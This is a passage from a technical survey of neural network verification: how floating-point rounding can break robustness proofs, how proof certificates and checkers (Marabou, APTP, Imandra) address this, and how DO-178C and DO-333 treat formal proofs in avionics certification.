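A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two. Double precision keeps 53 digits, single precision 24 and half precision 11. Most machine-learning libraries use single precision by default. Neighbouring numbers are further apart the larger they are, and between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴, double precision can represent only even whole numbers.

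The sum 2⁵³ + 1 therefore has no exact representation. It lies halfway between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2⁵³. A computer that evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gets 0. If it subtracts 2⁵³ from 2⁵³ first and then adds 1, it gets the correct answer, 1.

Each unit in a network adds up many products, and software libraries add them in different orders to suit different processors. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, does not specify the order. So the same file can give different outputs on two machines, which is why some counterexamples in the 2025 competition held on one machine and failed on another.

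The error has a limit that applies to every order. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a standard bound for a sum of n products wᵢxᵢ in a format with p significant digits. With u = 2⁻ᵖ, the error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · Σ|wᵢxᵢ|,

plus a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero. For a unit that reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the factor in front of the sum is about 0.005% in single precision and 47% in half precision. The bound depends on the size of the individual products, so large products that nearly cancel can leave a small total with a large error.

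### Theoretical and deployed soundness

Let h(x) be the exact value that a specification requires to be positive, and let hₑ(x) be the value computed in environment e, a combination of hardware, software and number format.

- A verifier has theoretical soundness if, whenever it answers "proved", h(x) > 0 for every x in C.
- It has deployed soundness in e if, whenever it answers "proved", hₑ(x) > 0 for every x in C that the number format of e can represent.

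On some hardware the order of additions can change from run to run. In that case, every value that e might produce has to be positive.

The three-unit example network f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) is never negative over the real numbers, but its computed output can be negative in single precision. The smallest single-precision number above 1 is x = 1 + 2⁻²³, and for this input x + 1 rounds to exactly 2. Adding the three terms from left to right then gives 2 − (2 + 2⁻²²) + 2⁻²³ = −2⁻²³, or about −0.0000001, while adding them from right to left gives 0. A theoretically sound verifier may therefore correctly prove that f is never negative, and the property still fails on a machine that adds from left to right.

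### Interval bounds and summation order

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants can be sound in theory but unsound for the deployed network, even when they round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This outward rounding guarantees that the interval contains the exact result, but the deployed network's result may lie outside it.

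| Order of operations, in double precision | Network's result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Both intervals contain the exact answer, 1. A verifier that subtracts first could use its interval to prove that the result is above 0.5, but a network that adds from left to right would output 0.

If the verifier performs the same operations as the network, in the same order and at the same precision, its interval contains the network's result, because rounding to the nearest number never gives a smaller result than rounding down or a larger one than rounding up. Extra precision in the verifier can break this guarantee. For example, a single-precision network computes 2²⁴ + 1 as 2²⁴, while a double-precision interval for the same sum contains only the exact value.

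Checking every order is impractical, since there are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time. Szász and colleagues argue that deployed soundness is computationally much harder to achieve than theoretical soundness. They tested several well-known verifiers, and none was sound for every deployment. Because they designed their test networks to expose this weakness, the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks are affected.

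### False proofs for ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration on ordinary trained networks that rounding errors can invalidate a robustness proof, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They took 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images that the complete verifier MIPVerify had proved robust, and dimmed each one until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then searched for counterexamples using five implementations of the network's convolution layers, some for ordinary processors and some for graphics processors. They found counterexamples for 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

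The incomplete verifier CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds were too loose to prove anything so close to the boundary, which protected it from rounding errors. However, loose bounds are not a reliable safeguard, because Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN gave a wrong proof.

Murray investigated whether looseness protects Lipschitz-based certification. This method calculates a constant L that limits how fast the gap between two class scores can change with the input. If the correct class leads by m at image x and m > Lε, the method certifies x for every change of Euclidean length up to ε. With L = 1.5 and ε = 0.3, a lead of 0.6 is enough, because it can shrink by at most 0.45.

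The certifier that Murray tested computes with exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified its code. It still issued false certificates because the networks ran in single precision. These covered radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, Murray's search found no counterexample for any certified test image.

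The results were worse for networks whose weights Murray had altered to magnify rounding errors. At the usual radii, 24 certificates were false for MNIST, 204 for Fashion MNIST (images of clothing) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9% of all CIFAR-10 certificates). These are minimum counts, since the search can miss counterexamples. Each altered network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The certifier could not detect the alterations because they hardly change the network's exact outputs. So someone who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier has more reason to worry about rounding than someone who trained their own.

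### Verifying the program that runs

One remedy is to follow the exact order of operations by verifying the network's source code. Software verifiers for C programs already model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. (A proof about source code still relies on the compiler to preserve the calculation, which certification has to address separately.)

Manino and colleagues illustrate the need for this with the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). Over the real numbers, it never decreases as x increases. In single precision, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but three representable steps higher, at about 15.00000286, the function falls to about 0.93749994. Single-precision numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, so when the program adds 1 to the larger input, the sum rounds up. The denominator grows by the equivalent of four steps while the numerator grows by three. This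 is a larger proportional increase in the denominator, so the quotient falls.

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 C programs, to test how well software verifiers handle such code. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Of the properties to be checked, 450 are true and 462 are false. For functions with one input, the researchers found the right answer by testing every possible single-precision input. Other answers follow from how they constructed the program or from a known counterexample. For 125 of the true properties, taken from VNN-COMP, they had to trust verifiers that assume real arithmetic.

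Eight software verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time for each program:

| Verifier | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Wrong proofs | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

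On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and incorrect ones on 3%, and left 86% undecided. Almost all the errors were false alarms. Across the eight tools, 29% of "violated" verdicts were wrong, compared with 4% of "proved" verdicts. All ten wrong proofs came from PeSCo on networks that encode logic puzzles.

Many false alarms involved functions from C's mathematical library, such as the exponential, whose code the verifiers did not have. When Manino and colleagues supplied that code, CBMC and Pinaka made far fewer errors on the programs that use these functions. But the verifiers then had more code to analyse, and ESBMC decided fewer of the programs.

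Scale is the larger obstacle. The average verifier gave a correct verdict on 42% of the programs that contain a single layer, but on only 3% of those with networks trained for control tasks. Between its 2025 and 2026 versions, ESBMC went from 10 wrong verdicts to none, but its correct verdicts also fell, from 231 to 114. Checking the exact program is therefore realistic for individual functions and small layers, but not yet for most whole networks.

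### Outward rounding and mixed-integer solvers

Outward rounding prevents a verifier's own arithmetic from producing a wrong proof, but it can slow the verifier considerably. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, measured this in July 2026 on nine instances of the SAT ReLU benchmark, with a five-minute limit and falsifiers switched off. On ordinary processors, where switching the rounding direction takes time, PyRAT uses outward rounding and decided only one instance. On a graphics processor, it relies on a library that cannot control the rounding direction, and it decided three instances, two of them wrongly.

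Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, uses outward rounding on graphics processors too. It made no errors but decided only two of the nine instances.

SAT ReLU is an extreme test of rounding, because a counterexample must make one output exactly zero and even a tiny error in a bound can produce a wrong proof. A tool may also give a wrong answer because it mishandles exact ties, and nine instances are too few to tell which cause is responsible.

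Mixed-integer programming can also model the network's rounding. Murray describes FMIPVerify, a 2024 tool by Shifu Yang and colleagues, which does this by treating values as intervals of real numbers. Yang and colleagues tested it on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of those in Murray's experiments.

Any such method also needs a solver that controls its own rounding errors. Tsao and Talbot gave Gurobi a system of equations with six unknowns and compared its answer with intervals guaranteed to contain a true solution. Three of Gurobi's six values lay outside the intervals, by between 10⁻¹⁴ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Errors that small matter only when the margin is close to zero, but a proof that ignores them is not strictly sound. Jia and Rinard point out that exact solvers exist, but a proof from one would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic.

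### Fixed-point arithmetic

Fixed-point arithmetic stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Adding them is exact as long as the total fits the format, so the order of additions no longer matters. Rounding happens only where the program shortens a result, and a verifier can model each such rounding exactly.

Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, encode this bit-level behaviour as a mixed-integer program. Their tool solved more instances than earlier methods based on logic solvers and took about a tenth of the time on instances both solved.

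Fixed-point arithmetic changes the network. Lohar et al. note that developers typically train networks in high-precision floating point on servers. Rounding the weights to coarser fixed-point values can reduce accuracy, and a proof for the original network does not apply to the converted one.

Jia and Rinard describe a related approach that works on floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, each exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computed sum is never wrong by more than E, and s₀s₁ is larger than 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact value. With s₀ = 1/256 and s₁ = 1/64, s₀s₁ is about 0.00006, so rounding removes errors of up to 0.00003, whatever the order of additions. The approach requires s₀ and s₁ to be large enough and E to be a reliable bound.

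### Adding the rounding error to the proof

Murray's own method keeps ordinary floating-point networks and adds an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz check. Let m be the lead of the correct class as the running network computes it at image x. The exact lead at x may be smaller than m by up to E₁. Moving to any input within distance ε lowers the exact lead by at most Lε. At the new input, the computed lead may be smaller than the exact one by up to E₂. The running network therefore keeps the same class throughout the region if

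m > Lε + E₁ + E₂.

With Lε = 0.45 and a lead of 0.6, the two rounding allowances must add up to less than 0.15. Murray calculates them layer by layer from the weights and checks that no value can grow too large for the number format.

A larger Lipschitz constant could not replace these allowances, because Lε shrinks towards zero as ε does, while rounding can change the output by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together.

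The table shows the percentage of test inputs that the method certified for networks running in single precision. For the last column, the method also used a double-precision run to measure part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | With rounding allowance | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
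| EMNIST-ByClass (letters and digits, 62 classes) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (47 classes) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The allowance for rounding errors removed more than half of the CIFAR-10 network's certificates. Rounding errors grow with the size of the whole input, and CIFAR-10 images are large compared with the small changes being certified. Network size does not explain the loss, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers and lost only about one percentage point. The allowance removed no certificates on any dataset in double precision, but the method certified nothing in half precision.

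Murray compared this with ERAN, an older verifier that adds a rounding allowance to each product in its DeepPoly bounds. These allowances accumulate across layers. On CIFAR-10, accounting for single-precision rounding cut the share of images that ERAN both classified correctly and proved robust from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray's settings undercounted ERAN's rounding errors. For Murray's method with measurements, the share fell from 35.95% to 27.52%. The two tools certified regions of different shapes, so the drops are more informative than the percentages themselves.

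Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that issues the certificates has no such proof. The theory also assumes that the computer rounds each operation separately to the nearest representable number, so it does not cover processors that combine several operations before rounding.

### How large a margin is enough

Rounding cannot overturn a proof whose margin is larger than all the rounding errors involved. Suppose a verifier calculates that h(x) is at least m for every x in C, and rounding in the verifier may have made m too high by up to V. Suppose also that hₑ(x) differs from h(x) by at most E throughout C. The deployed network then satisfies the property if

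m > E + V.

For "f is below 1.5", h is at least 0.5. In single precision, the rounding error in f for x between −2 and 2 is below 10⁻⁶ regardless of the order of addition, so the margin is at least 500,000 times the rounding error. For "f is never negative", the margin is zero, and even the smallest rounding error can matter. Murray found no counterexamples for ordinary test images at the usual radii because most of these images passed the check by a large margin and rounding errors in the original networks were tiny.

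Engineers can build the margin into the specification by requiring the verifier to prove h(x) > E + V instead of h(x) > 0. This may turn some "proved" verdicts into "unknown", but the remaining proofs also hold for the deployed network.

E has to be derived from the network's weights, the input region and the way the computer performs the calculation. Shrinking the input region slightly does not replace this step. Jia and Rinard warn against proving robustness at radius 0.1 and then claiming it only for 0.09999. The smaller radius excludes only inputs near the edge of the region, and rounding may change the class at an input well inside it. An arbitrary threshold for the scores is no safer, because a network can multiply its scores, and the errors in them, by any factor.

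A "proved" verdict does not include the margin, and the bound behind it can understate the margin because branch and bound usually stops working on a part as soon as its lower bound is positive. A recorded bound of 10⁻⁹ may belong to a part where the true minimum is 0.2. Setting the threshold at E + V from the start makes the verifier continue until it proves a large enough margin or runs out of time.

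## Proof certificates and independently checked results

A verifier usually reports only the word "proved", so anyone who relies on the verdict has to trust the whole program. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines of code. A proof certificate is a record of the verifier's proof that a separate, much smaller program can check step by step. If this checker is correct and accepts the certificate, the property holds even if the verifier has bugs.

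Anyone can check a "violated" verdict by running the network on the counterexample. In VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues recomputed the outputs from the counterexample inputs instead of relying on the outputs the tools reported. A proof that no counterexample exists has to cover infinitely many inputs, so its record is longer. It consists of a tree of cases that together cover the input region. Each leaf, a case that the verifier did not split further, needs its own evidence that it contains no counterexample.

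### A certificate for one leaf

Take the three-unit example network f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and the property "f is below 1.5" for x between −2 and 2. Splitting the range at x = 0 and using triangle bounds proves it. On the right half, the bound on the output y is 1 − x/2, so y + x/2 ≤ 1. A counterexample in this half would have to satisfy three inequalities:

| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
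|---|---|---|
| y + x/2 ≤ 1 | The network | 1 |
| −x ≤ 0 | The input range, x ≥ 0 | ½ |
| −y ≤ −1.5 | The violation, y ≥ 1.5 | 1 |

Multiplying each inequality by the number in the last column and adding the results gives

(y + x/2) − x/2 − y ≤ 1 + 0 − 1.5,

which simplifies to 0 ≤ −0.5. This is impossible, so the right half contains no counterexample. The certificate for this leaf is the list of multipliers: 1, ½, 1. The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel and that the right-hand side is below zero. It doesn't need to know how the verifier found the numbers.

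By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist exactly when a system of linear inequalities has no solution. For the false property "f is below 0.9", the third inequality becomes −y ≤ −0.9, and the same multipliers give 0 ≤ 0.1, which is true. No other multipliers give a contradiction either, because x = 0 and y = 1 satisfy all three inequalities. A verifier with a bug could still print "proved" for this property, but it could not supply a valid certificate.

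On the left half, the inequalities are y − x/2 ≤ 1, x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1.5, and the same multipliers give the same contradiction. The certificate therefore consists of one split and two lists of three numbers. The checker must also confirm that the two halves cover the range and that the first inequality in each half follows from the network's weights.

### Proof production in Marabou

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added certificates to the verifier Marabou. Whenever Marabou splits a ReLU unit into its active and inactive cases, it adds a node for each case to the proof tree. When its linear solver rules out a case, Marabou stores a vector of multipliers for the network's equations.

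These vectors need no multipliers for the limits on the variables, because the checker can work out which limits to use. In one example, the vector combines the equations into −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b = 0, where x₁ is at least 2, x₂ at most 1 and b at least 0. The checker sets each variable to the limit that makes the left side as large as possible. That maximum is −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so the left side cannot equal zero.

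Marabou also tightens the limits on its variables, often thousands of times in one run. Storing a proof of every change would take too much memory, and many changes never contribute to the final contradiction. Marabou therefore keeps only two vectors for each variable, for deriving its current lower and upper limits from those at the start of the case. Some deductions depend on the bend in a ReLU and do not follow from linear equations alone. For these, Marabou records which rule it used, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

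Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries (45 networks with four properties each). Marabou returned "proved" for 113 of them, and the certificates contained more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 per proof. The checker accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries. It rejected 77 leaves across the other 16, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. The researchers passed these leaves to cvc5, a logic solver with more reliable arithmetic, which showed within 20 seconds per leaf that none contained a counterexample, so Marabou's verdicts were correct despite the errors in some of its proofs.

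When a checker rejects a certificate, the verdict should become "unknown", not "violated". The rejection also shows which part of the proof needs repair, so a slower, more careful solver only has to examine that part.

Recording the proofs added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time, and checking them was usually much faster than finding them. But the experiments ran with several of Marabou's bound-tightening methods switched off, because the proof mechanism did not support them yet. The 5.7% does not include the time lost by doing without those methods. Two years later, *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still described proof production as compatible with only some of the tool's features.

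### Large proofs and smaller networks

Each leaf needs only a short list of numbers, but the number of leaves can double with every level of splitting. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens the proofs after the verifier has found them. Its best algorithm reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%.

Another way to get a shorter proof is to verify a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate in two parts. One part proves the property for a simplified network, and the other proves that the simplified network's possible outputs include every output of the original. Together they prove the property for the original network.

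For inputs from 0 to 2, the output of f's third unit always lies between 0 and 1. Replacing that unit with an unknown amount between 0 and 1 leaves a two-unit network whose output is at most 2. This bound proves "f is below 2.5". For "f is below 1.5", the simplified network has a spurious counterexample at x = 0, where its output could be as high as 2. The method would then restore some of the detail and try again.

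Marabou would supply the first part of the certificate, and CORA would construct the simplified network by merging units with similar output ranges. The method saves time by producing certificates only after a verifier has proved the simplified network safe. Elboher and colleagues expect smaller proofs but left the evaluation for later work.

### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou and is written in C++ with floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. It is much simpler than the verifier, but it can still have bugs and make rounding errors.

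Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, wrote a replacement in Imandra, a system that combines a programming language with a theorem prover. Their checker computes with exact numbers, and they proved in Imandra that if it accepts a certificate, the equations, limits and ReLU constraints it received have no solution. The proof first shows that a valid Farkas vector rules out every solution in a leaf. It then shows that any solution of a case would also solve one of the two cases below it, so the root has no solution if none of the leaves has one.

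Both checkers accepted every certificate tested for two small networks, one that predicts collisions between vehicles and one that controls a robot. The times are averages per query.

| Network | Certificates | Finding the proof | Marabou's checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions, 137 ReLU units | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation, 32 ReLU units | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

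The Imandra checker took almost five times as long as the verifier and between about 900 and 8,000 times as long as Marabou's checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing data in lists, which make proofs about the code easier but are slow to search. The test excluded 50 certificates that exceeded a 5-megabyte size limit.

The soundness proof does not yet cover the deductions that depend on the bend in a ReLU, so Marabou ran without them. Desmartin and colleagues say these deductions are essential for larger problems, and that other researchers could repeat the work in proof assistants such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq.

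### One format for several verifiers

Marabou's certificates can support only Marabou's own verdicts, and Zhou and colleagues give this as one reason other verifiers still need a soundness benchmark. Duong and colleagues designed a format called APTP (activation pattern tree proofs) that any verifier can use if it splits on ReLU units. They adapted α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to produce proofs in this format.

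An APTP file lists the leaves of the tree, each as a combination of active and inactive units. The file contains no multipliers, so the checker itself has to establish that each leaf contains no counterexample. For each leaf, the checker builds a mixed-integer program from the network file, the specification and the leaf's activation pattern, and passes the program to Gurobi. The checker is about 800 lines of Python.

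The test set contained 400 true robustness properties for 16 networks with up to 1.7 million parameters. A problem counted as solved if verification, proof generation and checking all finished within 1,000 seconds.

| Networks | NeuralSAT with the APTP checker | Marabou with its own checker |
|---|---|---|
| 8 fully connected, 200 problems | 186 | 69 |
| 8 convolutional, 200 problems | 177 | 1 |

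A slow verifier lowers these totals as much as a slow checker does, so they do not measure the checkers alone. The proofs that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT generated with two settings each provide more direct evidence. The APTP checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of them, depending on the tool and setting.

NeuralSAT's best configuration produced a median of 36 leaves per proof, with a median of 545 units still unstable in the problem the checker had to solve. For α,β-CROWN, the medians were 180 leaves and 179 unstable units. When hundreds of units are unstable, the checker may have to run its own search to check a single leaf. If the tree has only one leaf, the checker has to repeat the entire verification.

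Without multipliers, the files are smaller and a verifier can produce them more easily, but users have to trust Gurobi. Both verifiers can use Gurobi too, so a single Gurobi fault could affect both the verdict and the check. Duong and colleagues suggest guarding against this by using several solvers. A checker could also get Farkas multipliers from the solver and confirm them in exact arithmetic, though it would first have to split each leaf until only linear constraints remained.

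### Proving the verifier itself correct

A certificate can be used to check only the result of the run that produced it. A developer can instead prove once that the verifier's code is correct, which covers every later run. Desmartin and colleagues consider this nearly infeasible for a mature neural network verifier, and they know of no general logic solver whose code anyone has proved correct in a proof assistant.

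Proving a certifier correct is feasible when its method is relatively simple. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a Lipschitz-based certifier written and proved correct in Dafny. To calculate the Lipschitz constant L for two classes, the certifier takes the difference between their output weights and multiplies the length of that vector by bounds on how much each earlier layer can stretch distances. The proof works backwards through the network one layer at a time and takes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about vectors, as an axiom. The work also uncovered subtle bugs in an earlier, unverified certifier.

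A method this simple can give loose bounds. For f, the first layer stretches distances by up to a factor of √3 and the output weights, 1, −2 and 1, have length √6, so L is about 4.24, although the slope of f never exceeds 1. Since f(0) = 1, the method can use this L to prove that f is below 1.5 only for x within 0.118 of zero, although f is below 1.5 everywhere.

Researchers can also prove that the mathematical rules behind a verifier are correct without proving that its code is. Experts usually write such proofs by hand, but a talk at the programming languages conference SPLASH (2025) presented a way to automate them. Such a proof can expose a wrong formula for a bound, but not a bug in the code that applies it.

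Developers who prove a verifier correct have to update the proof whenever they change the verifier's code. With certificates, they can change the verifier freely, and only the checker has to stay the same. This stability also makes a small checker attractive for tool qualification in aviation.

### What users still have to trust

| Part | What could go wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Network file | The proof is about different weights from those in the deployed network | A checker that reads the deployed file, with the file's digital fingerprint in the certificate |
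| Specification | It has a wrong threshold or a reversed condition | Review, and trial inputs with known answers |
| Arithmetic | The checker or the deployed network rounds its numbers | Exact arithmetic in the checker, and a large enough margin |
| Checker | It has a bug, or the solver, compiler or theorem prover it depends on has one | A formal proof, or a second checker by other developers |

Checked proofs may not cover the step from the network file to the equations. In the 2022 experiments, Marabou simplified each query before it started producing a proof, so the certificates did not cover the simplification. The Imandra proof also starts from the equations that the checker receives, but Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend it to the original network and specification.

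A checker that uses exact arithmetic makes no rounding errors of its own, but the deployed network still makes them. This is how Murray could find false certificates from a formally verified certifier.

A Farkas certificate can help here because, unlike the verdict alone, it provides a margin. In the leaf above, the contradiction was 0 ≤ −0.5, and the multiplier for the violation was 1. Dividing 0.5 by 1 shows that f stays at least 0.5 below the threshold throughout that leaf. The smallest margin over all the leaves holds for the whole region, and engineers can compare it with the network's worst rounding error.

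### Witness validation in SV-COMP

SV-COMP already checks proofs on a large scale. In 2026, 16 validators for C programs analysed 229,118 witnesses that verifiers had produced, according to Beyer and Strejček.

A witness for a correct program typically contains invariants, which are statements that hold every time the program reaches a certain point. Suppose a loop starts with i = 0 and adds 2 until i reaches 100. The invariant "i is even and at most 100" helps prove that i never equals 51. The validator must prove that the invariant holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves it. Feed-forward networks contain no loops, so their proofs need a list of cases instead of invariants.

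Such a witness resembles an APTP file more than a Farkas certificate, because it guides a new proof and leaves much of the reasoning to the validator. Validators can therefore be complex programs and have bugs themselves. SV-COMP evaluates them in a separate track, which in 2026 included 135 handcrafted witnesses as well as those from verifiers. The correct answers for the handcrafted witnesses are known, so these witnesses can reveal a validator that accepts a bad one.

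SV-COMP supports several witness formats, but none covers every kind of proof. In 2026, verifiers could not supply correctness witnesses for memory safety or for the absence of data races, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination. VNN-COMP could similarly start by requiring certificates only on benchmarks with ReLU networks and excluding layers that current checkers do not support.

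### A record for unknown verdicts

An "unknown" verdict has no certificate because the verifier has neither proved nor disproved the property as a whole. It may still have proved a great deal before stopping, and most of that work is lost if it reports only "unknown".

Suppose a verifier uses interval bounds and repeated halving to try to prove "f is below 1.01" for x between −2 and 2, but runs out of time when only the piece from 0 to 0.125 is left. Its upper bound on that piece is 1.125, so the verdict is "unknown". The verifier has still proved the property on the other 96.9% of the range, which means the property can fail only in the remaining piece. The largest value it has computed is f(0) = 1, and the maximum of f therefore lies between 1 and 1.125.

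A useful record would contain this unfinished tree, with certificates for the leaves that the verifier has closed and the current bound for each open one. A checker could confirm the closed leaves as it does in a complete proof. Another tool could continue from the open leaves without repeating the rest, and an engineer could see which inputs need a fallback. APTP would need a small extension to support this, because it treats every listed leaf as proved.

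The record should also include the worst input found and how long the falsifier searched. To let others reproduce the result, it needs the tool's version, settings and random seed, and the reason the run stopped. A run that exhausts its memory could lose the tree, so the verifier should save the tree to disk as it works. If the tool stopped because it could not read a layer, there is no tree to save, and the error message is the most useful part of the record.

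## Soundness and tool qualification in certified avionics

Developers of passenger aircraft software have to satisfy a certification authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE issued around the end of 2011. Its companion document DO-333 sets the conditions under which a mathematical proof counts as evidence. Another companion, DO-330, covers tool qualification, which lets a developer rely on a tool's output without repeating the work by hand.

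DO-178C lists objectives to meet and leaves the development method open. The number of objectives depends on the software's level, which reflects the worst effect a failure could have: catastrophic for level A, hazardous for B, major for C, minor for D and none for E. Level A software has 71 objectives and level D has 26.

Developers turn the system's requirements into high-level requirements for the software, then into low-level requirements for individual functions, then into source code. A compiler translates the source code into the executable object code that runs on the aircraft. Developers verify the result of each step against the result of the previous one, using reviews and analyses for requirements and source code, and tests for object code. DO-333 explains when a proof can replace these reviews, analyses and tests.

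### The three demands of DO-333

Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the planned supplement in 2010 as members of the subgroup that drafted it. A developer who relies on a formal method must do three things:

- use only notations with a precise, mathematically defined syntax and meaning
- justify that the method is sound, so that it never asserts a property that may be false
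- describe and justify every assumption, for example about the range of the data or the target computer

*FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2020) says that the objective on the choice of method also applies to proofs about object code.

Current neural network verifiers would have difficulty with each demand:

| Demand | Difficulty | Possible remedy |
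|---|---|---|
| Precise notation | The ONNX file format does not fix the order of additions, so one file can describe several floating-point functions | Verify the source code, or allow for every order |
| Sound method | SobolBox and NNV's conformal method can answer "proved" when counterexamples exist | Count only results from methods that cover every input |
| Justified assumptions | Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, which the aircraft's computer does not use | Prove a margin larger than the rounding errors |

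Developers must also check that the formal statement is at least as strict as the requirement in words. Brown and colleagues warn that this is difficult when the formal notation is very different from the original wording.

### Why soundness is required and completeness is not

A proof lets the developer drop some of the tests for a requirement. If the proof is wrong, those tests are no longer there to find the error. An "unknown" verdict leaves the test plan unchanged, so an incomplete tool can waste a developer's time but does not weaken the evidence.

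Brown and colleagues note that a model checker, a tool that explores all possible behaviours of a model, may be unable to decide a property if the model is too complex. This inconclusive result is not a defect in the software, but the objective stays unmet until the developer satisfies it with a review, a test or another analysis.

DO-333 allows developers to combine verification methods, so one undecided property does not invalidate the proofs of others. Suppose a program has 40 low-level requirements, and a tool proves 34, refutes one and leaves five undecided. The 34 proofs count, but the developer has to correct the program to meet the refuted requirement and repeat any proofs that the correction affects. The developer uses testing to verify the program against the five undecided requirements.

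Testing is an adequate fallback for many requirements, but Brown and colleagues point out that a finite set of tests cannot in general verify that something always or never happens. Most properties in neural network verification have this form. A developer who tests such a property after the verifier returns "unknown" may satisfy the objective with weaker evidence than a proof would have supplied.

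### Proof in place of unit tests at Airbus

Airbus replaced some tests with proofs before DO-333 existed. In 2002 it used Caveat, a tool for C programs, to prove low-level requirements for software on the A380 instead of running unit tests, which check one function at a time. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, reports that DO-333 itself documents this case. (Moy manages SPARK, a competing language and toolset, at the software company AdaCore.)

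Caveat uses a deductive method. Each function has a contract, which states what the function may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its result. Suppose a function computes 2x + 1 and must never return more than 21. The tool works backwards from that limit and finds that the function meets it exactly when x is at most 10. If the contract restricts x to between 0 and 8, the tool only has to show that every value in that range is at most 10. It then checks that every caller passes a value in that range.

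When each function is proved separately against its contract, an inconclusive result usually leaves only that function to test. Astrée instead analyses a whole program for run-time errors and needs no contracts, but it cannot prove that a function computes the right value.

Replacing tests also changes how developers show that they have verified enough. With tests, they measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised. A proof already covers every input, so this measure would be meaningless. Brown and colleagues describe four checks to use instead:

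- The proofs cover each requirement completely, and someone has verified their assumptions.
- The requirements are complete, with an output specified for every input condition and an input condition for every output.
- No output depends on an input that it should not depend on.
- The program contains no unidentified code that never runs.

The second check matters because a proof cannot reveal a missing requirement. If the developer cannot show that the requirements are complete, they have to go back to measuring structural coverage.

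### Showing that properties survive compilation

A proof that source code has a property supports a claim about the aircraft only if the compiled program keeps that property. DO-333 therefore adds an objective, property preservation, for developers who use such a proof as evidence about object code.

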